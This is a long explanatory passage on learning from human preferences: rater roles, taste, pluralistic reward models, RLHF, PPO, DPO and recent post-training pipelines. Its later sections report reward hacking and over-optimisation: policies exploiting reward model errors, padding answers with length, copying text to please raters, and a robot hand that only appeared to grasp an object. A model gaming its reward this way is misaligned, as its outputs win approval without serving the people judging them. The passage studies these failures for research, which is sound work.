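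Problems arise when a project gives raters conflicting roles. A developer that wants a community's view defeats that purpose if it removes raters for disagreeing with the designers. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they could have applied company policy, their own views or the community's. This ambiguity may partly explain low agreement rates, though Coyne offers no experiment to test this. The most serious risk is that a company controls the result but says the public or the experts decided it, and so appears to share responsibility for any harm.

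Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. The company can decide whether its product sounds excited or neutral, so raters on that question extend the company's judgement. Questions about medication doses require expertise, and questions about offensive words require evidence of what a community thinks. Coyne would give a representative group a binding say on whether a chatbot should take a side on a disputed election. This is sensible, but a single answer can raise all four kinds of question, and somebody then has to decide how much each score counts. Coyne accepts this and replies that the developer must also choose what role raters play in that decision.

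Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill. The developer writes the prompts, selects the outputs and can discard the results, so raters may have no authority over it. Coyne responds that governments set up independent agencies that can overrule them, and a company could do something similar. The company would have to agree in advance to accept results it might dislike, which Coyne says developers seldom do explicitly.

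### Critics, crowds and the case against one taste

The case for hiring expert raters is much the same as Hume's. People who have practised an art and compared many works notice things that others miss, and a crowd's average may just reflect what is familiar. Taste Labs, a startup founded by Thais Castello Branco, raised $18.5 million in June 2026 to build a business on this idea, beginning with design. Castello Branco calls taste "the bar of quality in the absence of correctness" and regards it as a skill people can train. According to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure* (2026), the company vets people for aesthetic judgement, has them nominate others, and sells the resulting preference data and rubrics to AI developers. One of its investors, Amplify Partners, describes its products as "tools to collect judgment, not preference". The two can differ when,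 for example, a designer loves a cluttered page but judges that it fails its readers.

But qualified critics can be wrong together. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* gives the example of the Paris Salon, whose jury rejected the Impressionists in the sort of joint verdict that Hume described. A network whose members nominate each other may be especially prone to this kind of error, because people tend to nominate those whose taste they share.

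Hume thought that time corrects such errors, since fashions fade while Homer continues to please readers, but a company training a model this year can't wait that long. A better reply for Taste Labs is that it first aims only to teach models to recognise poor work, before they adapt to individual tastes. Critics who disagree about which of ten posters is best may still agree on which two are terrible.

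Anthropic made a similar choice in building TASTE, a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared the proposals in pairs, and the company looked for cases where they agreed. The test has 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with 77% of its labels. This selection gives a firmer standard, but only for questions the experts don't seriously dispute.

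*The Algorithmic Eye* proposes that language models may be the closest thing yet to Hume's true critics, because they have access to more works than any person and have fewer personal prejudices. But *Can Machines Learn Taste?* points out that good books are a tiny part of what these models learn from. Finding out whether a model had picked up the standard of those books or that of the average web page would still require human critics.

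Another view is that the raters should be a representative sample of the system's future users. Experts may prefer what impresses other experts, and they have no special right to decide how a chatbot talks to millions of people. Ordinary raters may also judge better than their reputation suggests. Prolific reports that in its data, substance counted about 2.5 times as much as surface features, and longer answers had no general advantage. The company supplies raters, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

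It is hard to know what such a sample should represent. Prolific also found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences between people. If that is right, a pool could match the census and still contain far too many people who like long answers. A large random sample would get the mix of tastes roughly right without anyone having to measure them, but paid raters aren't a random sample, because they signed up to judge AI outputs for money.

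Others object that there is no single taste to sample. In Adobe Design's *Taste over haste*, the design educator Marta Handenawer says that what people call good taste often reflects social conditioning. Your Brain on Money's *Can you buy taste?* attacks Taste Labs, arguing that taste is not a pattern anyone can extract and train a model on.

In a 2002 essay, the investor Paul Graham argued against the view that taste is just personal preference. If it were, he wrote, everyone's taste would already be perfect and no designer could get better at the job. In *Is There Such a Thing as Good Taste?* (2021), he again argues that denying good taste leads to obviously false conclusions.

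This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no work is better than any other, but it doesn't show that there is only one good taste. A comedian can get better at comedy, and a tragedian at tragedy, even if nothing settles which of them wrote the better play. A single reward score depends on there being one good taste, because it ranks every answer to a prompt in one order. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* concludes that machines can learn "a taste", meaning that of a particular person or panel at a particular time. This claim is much easier to defend, and it means the developer has to say whose taste it is.

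### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to collect preferences from a wider range of people. The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices made by raters from several countries and record which rater made each one. Such data is expensive, and it doesn't help much if the developer pools it into one score in the usual way.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, measured how badly a popular reward model of the time handled disagreement between people. For 150 pairs of answers, they asked three people to estimate how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one right answer, such as what the capital of France is, but at only 0.57 for questions with several acceptable answers, such as which season is best.

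The researchers then retrained the model to give two answers widely different scores only when people were likely to agree on which was better. In a very small test, on 25 pairs from PRISM, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66. They couldn't afford to have people judge the training pairs again, so they used ten simulated votes per pair from a language model, which may misrepresent the people it imitates.

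A developer who can perfectly predict that people will split 60–40 still doesn't know who the 40% are or what else they like. To learn this, the developer can train several reward models, one for each type of rater. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices, and another that searches for a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed splits. The system can show the user several answers, write a compromise, let the user choose a rater type, or pick one at random.

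This approach needs more than one comparison from each person, because single votes can look the same whether everyone is torn or two camps hold fixed opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types, under fairly mild assumptions. The 20 people who ranked the essays C, B, A would then show up as a group, because those who chose C over B would also tend to choose B over A.

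At the extreme, every person has a separate reward model. Nobody will sit through the thousands of comparisons it would take to train one from scratch, so researchers build personal models from shared parts. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses this form:

$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y)$$

Here the $v_k$ are $K$ scoring functions learned once from many people's choices, and the weights $w_{nk}$ describe how much person $n$ cares about each. Adding a person means estimating only $K$ weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

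Freedman then has the personal models vote as a jury. A language model writes several different answers to a prompt, each personal model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices, because near-duplicate answers can't change the result in the way they change a Borda count's. Anyone can inspect the votes, and as public opinion changes, the developer can replace jurors without retraining the shared parts. So far, Freedman has tried this only with simulated raters.

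The jury needs more computation for every answer, since the system has to generate several candidates and rank them all. Someone whose taste doesn't fit the shared scoring functions will be poorly represented. The developer also still has to choose a voting rule, though that choice is now visible. A system could avoid the vote by answering each user according to that user's own reward model, but it would risk continually telling people what they already think. Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want limits on personalisation for this reason.

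Other methods drop the single score but still look for one policy to serve everyone. Their main advantage is that they can represent cyclic preferences, which scores can't. For example, two thirds of people may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model with more detailed features can even fit such data worse in one respect, because it separates outputs that a cruder model would treat as the same, which can reveal more cycles.

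A maximal lottery deals with a cycle by choosing at random. It assigns probabilities $p$ to the outputs so that no other set of probabilities $q$ would beat it on average:

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

In the cycle above, it gives each output a probability of one third, which is also the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If one output beats every other by a majority, as blue does in the five-person example, that output gets all the probability.

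A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to solve this directly. Nash learning from human feedback approximates the solution by training. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best worst-case chance of beating any rival policy $\pi'$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In practice, the policy competes against versions of itself. It produces pairs of outputs, a model trained on people's choices predicts which one they would prefer, and training makes the winners more likely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried such a method on their colour data. The model named blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. The test used simulated people and only three words, so it is better evidence for the theory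 than for how a chatbot would behave.

A mathematical argument also supports maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues divide the highest average satisfaction that any policy could give people by the average satisfaction that a particular method achieves, so a lower ratio is better. The worst-case ratio depends on $\eta$, a number that is large when people's choices reliably reflect their satisfaction. For large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio is about $\eta/2$ for a maximal lottery, and no method that gets one comparison per person can do better. For the Borda winner, it is at least about $\eta$. The maximal lottery's guarantee is therefore better by a factor of two or more, but this applies to the worst possible population, and the methods might differ little in an ordinary one.

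Nash learning has its own drawbacks. It has to predict the result of each pairing instead of scoring each output once. Exact copies of an output don't disturb a maximal lottery, but slightly different copies still can. Any majority, however narrow, also decides the outcome entirely. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two almost tied answers, where a slight majority prefers the first. Without a KL penalty, both ordinary RLHF and Nash learning will produce the first answer every time. If a few people changed their minds, both would switch entirely to the second.

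Kim and colleagues would rather have each answer appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this exactly. Suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody ranks B first. If people instead divide equally among all six orders, every pair still splits 50–50, but a third of people rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy that fits that range, so their guarantee is weaker than exact proportionality.

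Giving each answer in proportion to how many people favour it is attractive for stories and favourite seasons, but it would be dangerous for medication doses, because the system would give a wrong answer about as often as people believe it.

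## Training a language model on the learned judgement

A reward model only scores summaries. To get better ones, a developer also needs a model that already writes passable summaries, and a way to train it to write summaries that score higher.

After only its first training, a language model is a poor starting point because it just continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of development, gives the example of a model that responds to a quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to many prompts and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, this took about 13,000 prompts.

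Stiennon and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate examples treats important errors, such as inventing a fact, the same as unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. The model also learns to copy the bad examples along with the good ones. Preference data can correct both faults because it shows which outputs people consider worse.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the language model generates N outputs, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring output. Suppose each output has a 5% chance of being excellent and the reward model always scores excellent outputs above the rest. The chance that the user sees an excellent output then rises to 51% with 14 outputs and 96% with 64.

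The drawback is that the model must generate N outputs for every question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the benefit levelled off at about 128 outputs in conversation, and they considered even moderate values of N impractical for everyday use.

Best-of-N is still useful for testing a scoring method because it needs no further training. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. As N grew, the summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen using the reward models.

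### The RLHF objective

RLHF moves the expense from use to training. It changes the policy so that a single attempt is likely to score well. For each prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

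Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the initial model. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The KL weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single output, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the output has become. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, that summary loses $2.3\beta$ points. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is only 0.23 points, so a modest gain in score outweighs it.

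Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to encourage the policy to keep producing varied outputs instead of converging on one. The penalty also stops the policy from drifting towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores may be meaningless.

The usual training method can't maximise this objective directly. A policy writes by picking one token or another, so there is no smooth path from the final score back to the network's parameters. Early RLHF projects used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead. One update goes roughly like this:

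1. The policy writes an output for each prompt in a batch, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores each finished output, and the computer subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A further network, called the value network, estimates the score the policy was likely to get. If it expected 0.7 and the output got 1.2, the output did 0.5 better than expected.
4. The computer adjusts the policy to make the tokens in better-than-expected outputs more likely and those in worse-than-expected outputs less likely. It limits how far any one update can move these probabilities, so a few lucky outputs can't change the policy abruptly.

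The policy then generates new outputs, and the cycle repeats with no human taking part. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage.

PPO needs a lot of computing power because it runs four networks: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value network. Training the summary project's 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialised chip for 320 days. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the value network. Instead, the policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's score is compared with the group's average.

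Training for raters' approval can also damage other skills. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary training on the kind of text originally used to train GPT-3, and raters liked the resulting model just as much as the one trained without it.

### How a majority taste takes over

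It is possible to work out exactly which policy the RLHF objective favours. For one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

$$\beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It takes the starting model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

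Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and 75% of raters prefer the first. The odds in its favour are 3 to 1, so its Bradley–Terry score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the second answer's. The best policy gives the first answer with odds of $3^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds of the first answer | How often the policy gives it |
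|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

Only a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split. These settings are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. With no penalty, the policy gives the first answer every time, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses as "preference collapse".

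This sharpening is useful if the other 25% of raters missed a factual error, because the policy then gives the wrong answer far less often than the raters chose it. If they just liked a different style, a quarter of the public will almost never get the answer they prefer. The score gap is the same in both cases, so training treats them the same way.

The best policy also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gives the first answer only 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 25% of the time at a weight of 1, 50% at 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability under the best policy, however high its score.

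Best-of-N sharpens differently because it uses only the order of the scores. In the original example, it returns the first answer 75% of the time with two attempts and 99.998% of the time with 16. These figures would be the same if just 51% of raters preferred the first answer. RLHF also takes the size of the gap between scores into account, so with a weight of 0.1 it would give the first answer about 60% of the time in that case.

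A chatbot is unlikely to produce these exact percentages, because real training only approximates the best policy and a real prompt has a vast number of possible answers. The percentages still show how strongly a small KL weight favours the majority.

### DPO: training on the choices directly

The formula for the best policy also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues saw that if each set of scores leads to one best policy, it should be possible to work backwards from a policy to the scores it would be best for. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the score gives

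$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

This looks useless at first, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ possible outputs that are 48 tokens long. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every output to a given prompt. When one score is subtracted from the other, it cancels:

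$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

As before, $y_w$ is the output the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other. The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown best policy:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

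This formula is easy to compute because we can calculate the probability a language model gives to any text. Training needs only the policy and its frozen copy, and doesn't require the policy to generate any text. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the first answer 90% of the time, exactly as in RLHF, so DPO favours the majority in the same way.

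Each DPO update makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in reward model training, the push is strongest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Suppose the policy has already doubled the probability of the chosen summary and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the formula now gives the rater's choice a probability of 80%, so the push weakens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is only 53%, and the push is almost as strong as at the start. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting of pairs, the language model could degenerate.

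Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

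These results were good evidence for the simpler method, but its inventors produced them using models with at most 6 billion parameters. The comparison with PPO was also incomplete for conversation. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a small language model with only its initial training, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO.

### What DPO gives up

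Most pairs are judged only once, so in the data the winner has won 100% of the time. If a policy could fit each pair separately, it could always lower the DPO loss by increasing the winner's advantage, and the KL weight would no longer limit this. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids the problem by setting a fixed target for the advantage, so that exceeding the target raises the loss.

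The DPO loss also depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls from 10% to 8% while the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 1%. The loss improves, although the policy now gives the chosen answer less often. The lost probability must go to other answers, which people may not have judged.

RLHF is less exposed to this because the policy keeps generating new outputs and the reward model keeps scoring them. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that methods like DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the outputs of every policy under consideration. For methods like PPO, covering the best policy's outputs is enough. They also cite experiments in which PPO did better than DPO when the preference data lacked variety. A compromise is to run DPO in rounds, collecting judgements of the policy's latest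 outputs before each round.

### The results that established the method

The summary project was RLHF's first clear success with language. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the people who wrote the posts. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

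Models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its imitation-trained counterpart. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered. For the post about the beach date, the imitation-trained model wrote only that the man was going on a date with a girl he had just met, while the feedback model mentioned that it was his first date ever.

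These figures don't show that comparisons were the best way to spend the money. Collecting them took thousands of rater hours, so Stiennon and colleagues were unable to test how well the model would have done if people had put the same effort into writing high-quality summaries for it to imitate.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a user might type. Raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

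GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had no training in following instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with the model that had only imitated human demonstrations shows more about the effect of RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time in that comparison, so the preference training added a good deal beyond the demonstrations. Raters who had not contributed to the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had.

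InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It still accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Raters put helpfulness first when they judged outputs for training, but Ouyang and colleagues changed the standard for the final evaluation, asking them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

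### A failure with music

Smaller projects did not always get similar results. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern tried the method alone on tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes 23 rounds of generating tunes, comparing them and retraining, with about 7,400 ratings overall. In a blind test at the end, Gwern preferred the tuned model's pieces in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. This is close enough to half that the training may not have affected quality, though it did seem to reduce repetition.

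The reward model was inaccurate, and the policy easily exploited its errors. Gwern mainly suspected a shortage of ratings, since some tasks in OpenAI's 2019 project had needed up to 60,000. But 900 comparisons had been enough for the backflip. The number needed therefore depends heavily on the task, and a tune can go wrong in many more ways than a backflip.

OpenAI's published code automatically gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place, a rule meant for English prose. Music in ABC notation rarely contains full stops, so every tune got the same score and the policy had nothing to learn from until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

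### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training. *What Broke & Why* gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that passes tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same order, with DPO used for preference training.

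Other developers finish with preference training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained its model in 21 environments at once, covering mathematics, code, science and much else, and then on repairing real software. A separate RLHF stage followed, although Nvidia had also used its reward model throughout the training in the 21 environments. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning made up almost entirely of checkable tasks, followed by a short RLHF stage for chat. The idea is to build ability on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers before adjusting how the model deals with people.

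These stages often reuse existing human comparisons. Nvidia's reward model for Nemotron 3 Super is a large language model that reasons about answers before judging them. Nvidia trained it on HelpSteer3, an existing set of human preferences, along with some Chatbot Arena votes and some newer human judgements. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar model to compare every pair of outputs that the policy writes for a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 outputs, and gives good answers a bonus for being concise. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that uses no new human judgements. It scores answers with a publicly available reward model from the Skywork team and subtracts points from those that are too long.

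*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the policy itself for tasks that a program can't check. The policy grades outputs against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to grade well using a small, varied set of human judgements.

The mathematics of DPO applies to winning and losing answers from any source, so it has also been used for purposes that have little to do with taste. *Olmo 3* uses it to improve reasoning, by pairing a decent answer with a noticeably worse one so that the model can learn from the difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's data contains 125,000 pairs made by such a rule and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Nvidia sorted answers about images by whether they were correct and used the results in a training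 stage that combines DPO with a second method.

A developer whose tasks all have checkable answers may skip preference training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving out RLHF, and adds that errors in a learned reward model could have outweighed the useful signal.

Preference training is now mostly used for qualities that no program can check. Nvidia used its final RLHF stage to improve how Nemotron 3 Super follows instructions and interacts with users generally. It also gave the reward model written principles to guide the policy on safety and on questions about its identity. Liu and colleagues likewise see checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because such rewards don't directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

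Training on the learned judgement may matter less for safety than earlier training does, at least in some models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials used after initial training. But *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by one of the company's research teams, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from initial training and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warns that the finding may not apply to other developers' models or to future versions of Gemini.

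## Where raters' choices and quality come apart

A policy can get high scores for poor outputs either because the reward model mispredicts what raters would choose or because it correctly predicts that they would choose the worse output. More comparisons can improve the model's predictions, but they can't fix a mistake that raters share.

To find out whether the reward model or the raters are at fault, a developer can show raters the outputs the reward model scores highest. If the raters dislike them, the reward model is wrong. If the raters like them but a better-informed judge doesn't, the problem lies with the raters.

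### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With light training, the summaries improved. With more training, they fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the raters' choices, an effect called over-optimisation. The raters could see that these summaries were bad, so the error was in the reward model.

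Measuring this curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the winner in 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

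The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula described each curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both constants have different values for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning.

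Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The divergence for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 outputs per prompt. With 60,000 outputs the gain is still 1.16, and it would reach zero only at about 200 billion. Best-of-N over-optimises slowly because each further increase in $d$ requires many more outputs. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

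Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still fit the results.

They suggest two main causes, the first of which is noise. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, picking the outputs with the highest scores partly picks those whose errors raised their scores most. When the errors vary as much as quality does, only about half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality would still rise with the score, though, so noise like this can't explain why quality falls. The fall probably comes from the second cause, outputs unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants.

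Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

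DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

### How to limit over-optimisation

The easiest remedy is to stop training early. The KL penalty appears to work mainly as a form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

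A developer still has to decide when to stop optimising the policy against the reward model. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the limit on how far the policy may diverge should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises the limit by only a small, fixed amount. If the limit grows faster than this, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. If it grows more slowly, the developer misses some of the improvement the comparisons could provide. In their tests, the predicted gain from more data held up even when a third of the choices were wrong, but they tested best-of-N and an idealised form of RLHF instead of training policies.

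Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,b\,d$. They derived this result by assuming the constants stay the same from round to round, and didn't test it. Fresh comparisons also don't change the loss from random noise.

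A developer can also train several reward models and trust an output only if most or all of them score it highly. Their random errors differ, so an output that exploits one model's errors may not score highly with the others. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which these ensembles helped. One of them, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Ensembles fail when all the models share the same error, as models trained on the same raters' choices often do.

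Real raters sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want, as they did with the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model can't reveal such errors, because it is right by definition.

### Length

A preference for long outputs can come from the reward model, the raters or both. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on small edits that improved a summary, some of which also shortened it. When an edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while raters preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model was therefore biased towards length even by the raters' standard. The raters may have had a milder form of the same bias, since they preferred the improved version less often for shortening edits than for edits overall. But shortening edits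 may also have been harder to recognise as improvements.

Length is easy for a network to detect and often goes with something people want, such as more information. A policy can then earn reward by adding words without adding information. How much reward it earns this way depends on where the comparison data come from. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 public datasets and found that the wordier answer tended to win in one, Nectar, and to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K.

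Developers can correct for length when they evaluate a model, choose its training data or train it. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected their evaluation for length, the rate at which raters preferred their models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about five percentage points. This correction gives a fairer estimate of quality, but the model still writes long summaries. The researchers also limited summary length in the training data, but the reward model's results on shortening edits show that this didn't remove the problem either.

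Building a correction into training is more direct, but it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model, but quality still fell with further training, perhaps more than without the correction. A policy that can no longer gain by writing longer responses may exploit some other feature instead.

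### Copying

OpenAI's first summary project shows what can happen when raters have a shortcut. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human choices, and it became what they called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

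That result is less impressive because a much simpler program also did well. The program, which just copied the first three sentences, beat the human-written summaries for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and narrowly beat the trained model on both.

The raters had some reason to like copying, because a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for the posts and 29 for the articles. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or joined sentences wrongly. The raters' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, and didn't mention copying.

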